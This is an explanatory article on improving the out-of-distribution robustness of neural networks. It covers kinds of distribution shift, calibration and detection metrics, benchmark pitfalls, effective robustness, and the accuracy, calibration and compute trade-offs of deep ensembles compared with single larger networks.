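# Methods for improving the out-of-distribution robustness of neural networks, and their computational cost

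## What out-of-distribution robustness is, and how it and its cost are measured

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The usual way to test a neural network is to hold back some of the available examples during training and count the errors it makes on them. A low count suggests that the network will do well on future data from the same source, but it is much weaker evidence about data from elsewhere. Deployed networks often receive such data, for example when a tumour classifier is used at a hospital that stains its slides differently, or a wildlife classifier is given photographs from a camera at a new site. Accuracy then drops, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes to the level of guessing.

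Methods for improving out-of-distribution robustness differ widely in how much computation they need. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their predicted probabilities, so it needs several times as much computation as one network. Many other methods only change how a single network trains, and some of those add almost no computation. Whether they match the methods that need more depends on what counts as robustness and as computational cost, so both need definitions first.

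The training distribution is the probability distribution P(X, Y) that produced the training inputs X and their labels Y. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from that same distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network f with the smallest average loss on the n training examples,

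(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that ERM assumes test examples from the training distribution, and that nobody can test this assumption.

Regularisation is any change to training that restricts or smooths what the network learns, such as a penalty, added noise or altered inputs. The most common penalty, weight decay, adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where w is the vector of all the network's weights and λ sets the strength. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, this penalty multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. The ERM baselines in published comparisons usually include some regularisation. For example, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train their ERM baseline for natural images on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured pictures, so a regulariser that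 beats it improves on a network that already has a fair amount of regularisation.

### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(Y|X), does not. A standard example is Camelyon17, a collection of breast-tissue slides from several hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) attributes its shift largely to differences in staining and imaging between hospitals, which do not change whether the tissue contains a tumour.

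Group proportions can also change between training and test data. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs on which networks learn to recognise hair colour. In the version that *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes, the training photographs show mostly blond women and black-haired men, while the test photographs show mostly blond men, who also appear in the training set but much less often. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on particular subgroups is unacceptable.

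The problem with CelebA is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the input x into core features, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and spurious features, whose distribution given the label changes.

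Finally, the test data may contain new classes. ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has a companion set called ImageNet-O, which contains images of objects from classes ImageNet lacks. A classifier trained on ImageNet has no correct label for these images, so the best it can do is report low confidence.

### Accuracy, calibration and detection

A network cannot correctly label inputs from classes it was not trained on, so robustness includes three separate goals rather than accuracy alone. Accuracy under shift is the share of OOD inputs that the network labels correctly. Calibration under shift is how closely the network's confidence matches how often it is right on those inputs. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. OOD detection is telling apart inputs that belong to the training distribution from inputs that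 do not.

A method can help with one goal and hurt another because each goal depends on a different property of the output. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. Halving all of a network's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change, but confidence in the top class falls. This improves calibration if the network was overconfident and worsens it otherwise. Increasing a network's capacity by making it larger usually raises accuracy, but *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which added capacity harmed uncertainty estimates.

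Detecting out-of-distribution inputs can conflict with classifying them accurately. A network that has learned to ignore image noise is as confident on a noisy photograph as on a clean one, which helps it label the photograph but makes the noise harder to detect. A network can also fail at both tasks. If it identifies cows by the grass around them, it will be confident about an unfamiliar animal in a meadow. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives a theoretical analysis of why relying on such background features leads to high detection error. It also points out that researchers often define the detection task vaguely. The definition matters because it determines whether flagging a noisy photograph counts as a correct detection or a false alarm.

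Four measures recur. In the first two, p_c is the probability the network gives to class c, and y is the true class.

- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −log p_y, averaged over the test set; lower is better.
- The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, (p_y − 1)² plus the sum of p_c² over the wrong classes, averaged over the test set; lower is better.
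- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector rates a random OOD input as more foreign than a random ID input; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

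Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first class is correct, the NLL is 0.36 and the Brier score is 0.14. If the third is correct, they are 2.30 and 1.34. Both scores depend on accuracy and calibration, so either can improve because the network gets more answers right, its confidence is better calibrated, or both. ECE measures only calibration, so a useless network can do well on it. With ten equally common classes, a network that assigns 10% to each has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10%.

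### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from a few families of image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers train on one of them and test on a related test set with a shifted distribution. The sizes below come from Yu and colleagues.

| Test set | What it contains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
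| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test pictures with 19 artificial corruptions, such as noise and fog | 10 | 19 × 50,000 |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet pictures with 19 such corruptions at five strengths | 1,000 | 19 × 5 × 50,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions of the objects, such as paintings and sculptures | 200 | 30,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 1,000 | 50,889 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by closely repeating ImageNet's own procedure | 1,000 | 3 × 10,000 |
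| ImageNet-A | Unaltered web photographs that one standard network, a ResNet-50, got wrong | 200 | 7,500 |

Only the first two are synthetic. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. A gain on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of a gain on new photographs.

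DomainBed, the test suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, has seven datasets, each divided into domains that share a set of classes. PACS, for instance, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The protocol holds out one domain, trains a model on the others, measures its accuracy on the held-out domain, and repeats this for every domain.

This is the leave-one-domain-out protocol. It differs from leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which is one way to choose hyperparameters, the settings (such as step size) that training does not itself learn. Cross-validation holds out each training domain in turn and keeps the settings that do best on average. Hyperparameters can also be chosen by validating on held-back examples from the training domains, or on the hidden domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this last method an oracle and do not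 consider it a valid benchmark. ERM's average accuracy was 63.8% with cross-validation, 67.0% with held-back training examples and 68.9% with the oracle. This five-point spread is larger than the gap between ERM and any of the eight other methods under a single selection method, although most of it comes from one deliberately misleading dataset of coloured digits.

A small gain on DomainBed therefore means little unless the settings for both methods were chosen the same way. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that a later edition of DomainBed, with 14 algorithms, showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. The protocol also has a gap, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), because the definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, and a pretrained network may already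 have been trained on images like those in the hidden domain.

### When a test set stops being out-of-distribution

Pretraining raises the same difficulty for ImageNet-C, on a larger scale. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer OOD for networks trained on images scraped from the web, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. They searched LAION, a very large web-scraped dataset, and easily found images resembling these corruptions. They also noted that scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off. A good score might show robustness, or only that the network had seen such pictures before.

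LAION-C, Li and colleagues' replacement for ImageNet-C, applies six highly artificial distortions, at five strengths each, to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and others break it into vertical lines or overlay it with geometric shapes. To check that LAION-C differs more from web images than ImageNet-C does, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image sets as encoded by a neural network. The distance from LAION, a dataset of web images, was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

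The LAION-C paper also cites the benchmark's greater difficulty as evidence that it is more OOD. Difficulty alone is weak evidence, since a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys the information in the picture. To check for this, the researchers fine-tuned one network on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted images still contained much of the information.

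The best model tested scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human observer and 47.0% for the average human. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, and guessing would give about 6%. Large web-trained networks therefore seem to have become more robust, and not only because their training exposed them to blur. The comparison with humans needs some care, though, because the best person still narrowly beat every model on the mosaic and "glitched" pictures, and Li and colleagues suspect that models score well on heavily covered images by using bits of the background.

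Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web-scale data also risks contaminating style-based test sets, and they built subsets of LAION that are strictly OOD in style. The old corruption sets are still a real shift, however, for a network trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, without corrupted pictures.

### Effective robustness

Even on a sound test set, a higher OOD score may only mean that the network is more accurate overall. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under shift, compared with 5 for the first.

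Their remedy is to fit a baseline curve β through many ordinary models, giving the OOD accuracy one should expect at each level of ID accuracy. Effective robustness is what a model scores beyond that:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

If the baseline predicts 60% OOD accuracy for a network and the network scores 64%, its effective robustness is 4 points. Effective robustness alone can be misleading, because a method can lower both in-distribution and OOD accuracy and still land above the baseline curve. Taori and colleagues found this with networks trained on adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to fool a classifier. On one set of video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but adversarial training lowered OOD accuracy by an average of 8.5 points in the ResNet-50s compared. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative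 robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes.

Effective robustness is only as reliable as its baseline, which often fits very closely. Miller and colleagues plotted ID against OOD accuracy on probit axes, which stretch percentages near 0 and 100 so that a straight line can fit the data. Across 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a line explained 99.6% of the variation. On a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, changing the model size, the regularisation, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but not off it. Tuned regularisation can therefore raise OOD accuracy and have zero effective robustness, though the gain is still worth having, particularly when it takes little compute.

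A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Let the inputs of two classes form two round Gaussian clouds, and let the shift multiply the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, with a further displacement in a random direction. In many dimensions a linear classifier that knows nothing of that direction is almost unaffected by it, and Miller and colleagues prove that

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

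where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. With α/γ = 0.7, an ID accuracy of 80% goes with about 72% OOD, and 95% goes with about 88%.

The same model predicts that the trend can fail when a shift changes the shape of the clouds. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images does that, and the line then explained only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, the figure rose to 93%. ImageNet-A breaks the line for a different reason. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so weaker models score close to chance and stronger ones improve steeply, which bends the trend sharply.

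On Camelyon17, ID accuracy hardly predicts OOD accuracy. Networks with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, longer training gave slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets. In such cases, selecting models by ID accuracy misses those with the best OOD accuracy.

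Spurious features are the usual explanation for a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, because relying on them helps in one distribution and hurts in the other. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

A positive correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy over a whole test set may also hide a negative correlation on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was +0.86 across all 71,433 chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system, but −0.60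 on a subset of 55,000 of those X-rays.

The inverse correlations do not seem to be just an artifact of searching for them. Salaudeen and colleagues tested the subsets on models not used in the search, random subsets kept the positive trend, and on PACS the search found a clear inverse pattern in only 6% of the images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with a clean trend leave out the harmful shifts they are meant to measure. If so, a method's failure to beat ERM on them is weak evidence about how well it handles spurious correlations.

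The measure can also be misleading when models have different training data, because the baseline assumes that all models share one ID distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of web photographs, and reached contradictory conclusions depending on which dataset supplied the ID test set. It proposes controlling for accuracy on both test sets.

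### Counting the cost

Computation is easiest to count in passes through the network. Let F be the computation in a forward pass, which turns one input into a prediction. A backward pass, which determines how to change the weights, takes about 2F because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. One training step therefore takes about 3F per input for one network and 15F for five. Weight decay adds almost no computation. A method that needs two forward and two backward passes per step takes about 6F, or 2× the computation of a standard step.

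At inference, when the trained network is in use, each query requires only a forward pass, which takes F for one network and 5F for an ensemble of five. Training happens once, but total inference compute grows with every query. Training one network for ninety passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million images means processing about 115 million inputs at 3F each, or 346 million F in total, so inference has used as much compute as training after 346 million queries. A method that doubles training compute but leaves inference compute per query unchanged therefore uses much less compute overall than an ensemble of five, especially in a heavily used system.

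Memory is measured separately from computation. A network with 25 million weights at four bytes each takes 100 megabytes, and five such networks take 500. Training with the popular optimiser Adam also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to 400 megabytes per network, plus the intermediate results needed for the backward pass. Ensemble members trained one after another need only enough memory to train one network at a time.

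Latency, the wait for an answer, doesn't always rise with the amount of computation. An ensemble of five networks answers about as fast as one network if each runs on its own processor, but it may take five times as long if all five share a single busy processor. Training can also run in parallel because, as Abe and colleagues note, ensemble members don't depend on one another.

Hyperparameter search is the part of a method's compute that is easiest to leave out of a comparison. Suppose that finding good settings takes 20 training runs. A single network then takes 20 runs in total, and an ensemble of five takes 24 if it reuses the best settings and includes the network already trained with them. A regulariser may add little compute to each run, but if its strength also has to be tuned, trying five values with 20 runs each takes 100 runs. The resulting network still uses only a fifth of the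 ensemble's compute on each query. Fair comparisons need a lot of compute for the same reason. The first DomainBed experiments involved training 45,900 networks, with 20 random settings for each algorithm and hidden domain and three repetitions of the whole study.

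## Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles average the predicted probabilities of separately trained networks. Combining models is an older idea than deep learning; a random forest, for instance, combines many decision trees. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used ensembles not only to improve accuracy but also to get sensible confidence estimates, including on inputs unlike the training data. The main alternative at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of them. This requires large changes to the training procedure, whereas an ensemble only repeats ordinary training.

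### The algorithm

1. Choose the number of members, M. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each network its own random initial weights.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning one that a network minimises on average by reporting the true probabilities. The usual classification loss, NLL, qualifies, and so does the Brier score.
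4. For a new input x, run all M networks and average their probabilities: p(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y|x).

The original method optionally included training on adversarial images as well as ordinary ones. This helped on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Later comparisons mostly leave out adversarial training.

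Deep ensembles train every network on the full training set. Bagging, an older way of making ensemble members differ, instead draws N examples with replacement from a training set of N, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. Random initial weights and data order already made the networks differ enough, and each network did better with all the data.

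### Why averaging helps

The benefit is easiest to see in the Brier score. For one input, let pₘ be member m's vector of class probabilities, p̄ the average of these vectors, and e the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. A member's Brier score is ‖pₘ − e‖². Write pₘ − e as (pₘ − p̄) + (p̄ − e), square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations pₘ − p̄ add up to zero, which leaves

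average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = (1/M) Σₘ ‖pₘ − p̄‖².

The right-hand side is the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the classes. Abe and colleagues use the same identity, but their printed equation mistakenly swaps the two Brier scores.

Suppose there are two classes, and three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the true class. Their Brier scores are 0.02, 0.32 and 0.98, which average 0.44. The ensemble assigns the true class the mean probability, 0.6, and scores 0.32. The difference of 0.12 equals the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.06 for each class, summed over the two classes.

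When an ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, its Brier score is never worse than the average of their scores, on any input from any distribution. It can still be worse than the best member's score. The ensemble's accuracy, however, can be lower than its members' average accuracy. If three members in a two-class problem give the true class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, two of them are right, but the average is 0.43 and the ensemble is wrong. Over a whole test set, averaging usually corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

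The same variance makes the ensemble less confident than its members are on average. Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σ p_c², which is zero when one class has all the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance. In the first example, the members average 0.36 and the ensemble has 0.48. Networks tend to be overconfident, so the added uncertainty usually improves calibration, but averaging well-calibrated members can make the ensemble underconfident.

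### Why separately trained networks disagree

A deep ensemble improves on a single network only if its members give different predictions on the same input, a property called diversity. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) explained this diversity using loss basins, regions of weight space within which networks can be joined by a path of low loss. They argued that networks from the same basin make similar errors, and that ensemble members make different errors because their different initial weights lead them to different basins.

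Fort and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their weights and predictions. Snapshots from a single training run were similar in both respects. The weight vectors of two separate runs were almost at right angles, and their predictions differed much more. Fort and colleagues also made new networks from a finished one by moving its weights in random directions, sampling weights from a Gaussian distribution fitted to weights from the end of training, or applying dropout, which switches off random units. Even when the weights moved a long way, the predictions stayed close to those of the original network.

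They then tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on SVHN images of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. It was 0.384 between separate training runs and 0.153 between snapshots of one run. Sampling around a finished network gave 0.034 to 0.155, depending on the method.

The usual picture of basins has high-loss barriers between them, and the loss does rise on a straight line between two separately trained networks. However, Fort and colleagues could also join such networks by a curved path along which accuracy stayed fairly constant, as earlier researchers had done. The predictions still changed along the way. It therefore seems to matter less for ensembling whether a barrier exists than whether equally good networks make different mistakes. (For averaging weights, the straight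 line matters a great deal.)

Errors from separate runs are still far from independent. If two networks were each 90% accurate on ten classes and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 19% of inputs. Fort and colleagues found that real pairs disagree less than this. Random initial weights contributed more diversity than random data order. They also tested a method that uses less compute by training several networks in a single run, raising and lowering the step size in cycles and saving networks from each cycle. These networks were less diverse than separately trained ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

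Abe and colleagues dispute part of this account. In 13 ensembles, they compared ID and OOD inputs on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain, and found that the variance between members was nearly the same for both kinds of input. Ensembles therefore disagree more on OOD inputs because each member is less certain about them, and this disagreement is not a separate warning signal that a single network lacks. They also argue that one larger network does as well as an ensemble. Their OOD sets mostly contained familiar classes in new or corrupted photographs, so the result is weaker evidence about inputs from unknown classes.

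### Ensembles compared with other methods as shift grows

The most influential early comparison came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, 80 conditions in all. Besides ensembles of ten, the methods included two that use a single network:

- Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen to give good probabilities on held-back ID data. It costs almost nothing and cannot change which class scores highest.
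- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during training and again at inference, and averages the predictions of many passes through the network.

The table gives the median of each metric over the corrupted test sets. For ECE, it also gives the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of the test sets exceed. Lower is better for all metrics.

| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier, median | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet: Brier, median | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
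|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles were also the most accurate under shift on both datasets, but their advantage in calibration depended on the strength of the shift. On CIFAR-10, dropout was slightly better calibrated at the median. Temperature scaling, which takes almost no extra compute, did at least as well as the ten-network ensemble under mild shift, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.031 at the lower quartile. Under stronger shift, its calibration error was well above the ensemble's, because a temperature chosen on ID data may not suit shifted data.

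Monte Carlo dropout takes little compute to train and little storage, but it needs several forward passes per prediction. Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 passes per image, far more inference compute than an ensemble of ten networks needs. They found little improvement beyond about five passes, but even five take as much compute per query as an ensemble of five. On ImageNet, dropout also had a worse Brier score than a single ordinary network.

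Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks to check whether ensembles do better only because they contain more weights. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong shift. This result conflicts with the later claim of Abe and colleagues, who tested a much broader range of networks.

Ensembles did not do best on every dataset. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, a Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference beat them, although it was less accurate on ordinary digits and hard to get working on larger problems. On Criteo, a dataset for predicting ad clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some input values with random ones. The ensemble had the best Brier score until they had replaced about 60% of the categorical values, after which dropout did better. The ensemble's median ECE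 was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097 and worse than dropout's 0.085. An ensemble can therefore give better probabilities overall without being better calibrated.

The evidence on OOD detection was more limited. Temperature scaling produced the most uncertain predictions on SVHN, but a good detector must also stay confident on familiar images. A harder test used DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones, and counted any confident prediction on an unknown class as an error. Ensembles did best, but their accuracy was still below 65% on predictions made with at least 90% confidence.

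### What each extra member costs and adds

An ensemble of M networks needs M times as much computation for training and inference, and M times as much storage, as a single network. Parallel hardware saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. When memory is limited, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation, which trains one smaller model to match the ensemble's predictions.

The benefit does not grow in proportion to M. Since members differ only by chance, one can treat them as independent draws from all the networks that the training procedure might produce. Let V be the variance of predictions across all those possible networks. The expected Brier score of M members is then

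B(M) = B(∞) + V/M,

where B(∞) is the score of an infinitely large ensemble. Two members capture half of the possible improvement, five capture 80%, ten 90% and fifty 98%.

The ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues follow this formula closely. Fitting it to their scores for one and ten members gives V = 0.047, and with that value the formula predicts the scores in between to three decimal places.

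| Members | Error on ImageNet | Brier score, measured | Brier score, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.317 | fitted |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.275 | fitted |

Going from five members to ten doubles the computation and reduces error by 0.4 percentage points, whereas adding the second member reduced it by 1.7. These are ID results, but the formula applies to any input distribution. If a shift increases the disagreement V, each added member reduces error more, but the first five still provide 80% of the improvement. Consistent with this, Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of up to 50 members kept improving under shift, with most of the gain from the first five. Five is still a common choice, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

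### Making the members more different

Since extra members of the same kind soon add little, another option is to increase V by making the members less alike. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, did this by varying the training settings as well as the initial weights. Their procedure for an ensemble of size K, which they call a hyper-deep ensemble, starts from an ordinary random search over settings:

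1. Train 100 networks with random settings, here the strength of weight decay in six parts of the network and of label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels.
2. Build a group of K greedily, each time adding the network that most improves the group's score on validation data. The same network may enter more than once.
3. Retrain each chosen setting from K different initialisations, which gives up to K² networks.
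4. Select the final K from these in the same greedy way.

With K = 4, this takes up to 116 training runs. An ordinary ensemble that uses the best settings from the same search takes 103, so the difference is small for anyone who was going to search anyway. Someone who already has good settings needs only four runs for the ordinary ensemble. Inference with either ensemble takes at most 4× the compute of a single network.

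On CIFAR-100, a single ResNet-20 reached 68.2% accuracy, an ordinary ensemble of four 72.6% and a hyper-deep ensemble 74.2%. ECE fell from 0.064 to 0.059 and then 0.049, so ordinary ensembling did little for calibration here. On CIFAR-10, the hyper-deep ensemble was only 0.3 points more accurate than the ordinary one, and its ECE was slightly worse. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, all the ensembles beat the single network, but their mean accuracies were similar. Varying the settings thus helped most on ID data, and these results give little sign that it makes accuracy more robust. Every member was a tuned, regularised network, so regularisation and ensembling can be combined.

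*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the weighting of the training data, with OOD detection as the goal. It trains each member on a different share of the hardest examples. In an ensemble of five, one member learns from the half of each batch with the highest loss, the next from the hardest 62.5%, and so on up to a member that uses the whole batch. The idea is that hard examples often come from groups that are rare in training and may be common later.

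The method also records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, rather than only averaging the members' predictions. All the probability distributions that fit within these ranges form a credal set. The detector scores an input by the difference in uncertainty between the most and least uncertain distributions in the set, so it flags inputs on which the members disagree widely as out-of-distribution.

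Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and measured how well ensembles of different sizes detected images from five other datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, AUROC was 0.914 for five members, 0.921 for ten, 0.924 for fifteen and 0.925 for twenty. Across all five datasets, increasing the ensemble from five to twenty members raised AUROC by 0.008 to 0.013. Adding members therefore has diminishing returns for detection also, although the formula for the Brier score does not apply to it.

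How the members were trained and how the detector used their predictions mattered about as much as the number of members. An ordinary ensemble of twenty scored 0.906 on CIFAR-100, lower than an ensemble of five of the new members, and the same was true on the other four datasets. Computing credal sets from the twenty ordinary members raised the score to 0.916, so about half of the improvement with twenty members required no change to training.

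Training five of the new members took 6,568 seconds on one processor, 5% more than the 6,260 seconds for five ordinary ones. In the inference test, running the five networks took 1.9 seconds, but computing the credal uncertainty scores took another 116. An ordinary ensemble doesn't need that step, because its disagreement can be calculated directly from the averaged and individual probabilities.

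*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) builds a credal set from a single trained network instead of an ensemble. The method raises and lowers the network's raw score for one class, by the same amount on every input, until the likelihood of the training data falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. The probabilities at these two limits are the ends of the range for that class. This needs no further training. In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, ensemble-based methods detected OOD images only slightly better and needed up to ten networks. The single-network method also works with large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images to text and which few users could afford to train even once.

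## One larger network or broader pretraining instead of an ensemble

The computation used for an ensemble could instead train one larger network or train one network on more data. Most early studies compared ensembles only with their individual members, so they could not show whether an ensemble was the best use of that computation.

### Ensembles and larger networks under the same shifts

Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with a wide range of single networks. They took 137 CIFAR-10 networks (32 designs) and 78 ImageNet networks (78 designs) from earlier studies. They also trained ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and built each ensemble from four of a design's five runs. The shifted test sets were ImageNet-V2, the corrupted versions of both datasets, a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set called CIFAR-10.1, and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10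 but takes its images from ImageNet.

One experiment compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single wider network, a WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. They also improved on much the same images, with a correlation between their per-image gains over a single ResNet-18 of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because any better model gains most on the images that the ResNet-18 got badly wrong. But the two sets of gains were about as correlated as those of two equally good ensembles, or of two equally good single networks, so there is no sign that ensembling fixed a different kind of mistake.

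Abe and colleagues mainly tested whether ensembles have any effective robustness that single networks lack. They fitted one line of OOD against ID accuracy to the single networks and another to the ensembles, and the coefficients differed by at most 1%. There was no visible difference with NLL or the Brier score either. Ensembling therefore raises OOD accuracy, but only as much as one would expect from any change that raised ID accuracy equally. Ensembles that mixed four different designs of similar accuracy followed the same trend, as did methods that approximate ensembles with less compute, such as Monte Carlo dropout.

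Calibration is harder to test this way, because a single network's ECE on ID data is a poor predictor of its ECE under shift. Abe and colleagues therefore used a related measure that averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its ID and OOD values follow a line, and ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar ID calibration. On ImageNet, the networks split into two groups with different trends, so the baseline is less clear, but ensembles did not stand out from it.

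These results fit the finding, described in the previous section, that members disagree no more on OOD inputs than on ID inputs about which they are equally uncertain. The comparison does not always give this result. When Abe and colleagues repeated it on a small artificial problem with a Gaussian process, a model that allows exact Bayesian inference, the model's variance was much higher outside the range of the training data, even at equal levels of noise.

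These results don't show that a single network needs less computation than an ensemble, because Abe and colleagues matched models by performance, not computation. They say the choice depends on practical matters such as the computation available. They also note that it isn't always easy to train one network that matches an ensemble, whereas building a four-member ensemble only requires training the same kind of network four times. The equivalence between single networks and ensembles may not extend to detecting unknown classes.

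### Which option takes less computation

Making every layer of a network k times as wide multiplies its number of weights and its computation by about k², because each layer then connects k times as many inputs to k times as many outputs. A single network that takes as much computation as an ensemble of four is therefore only twice as wide as one member.

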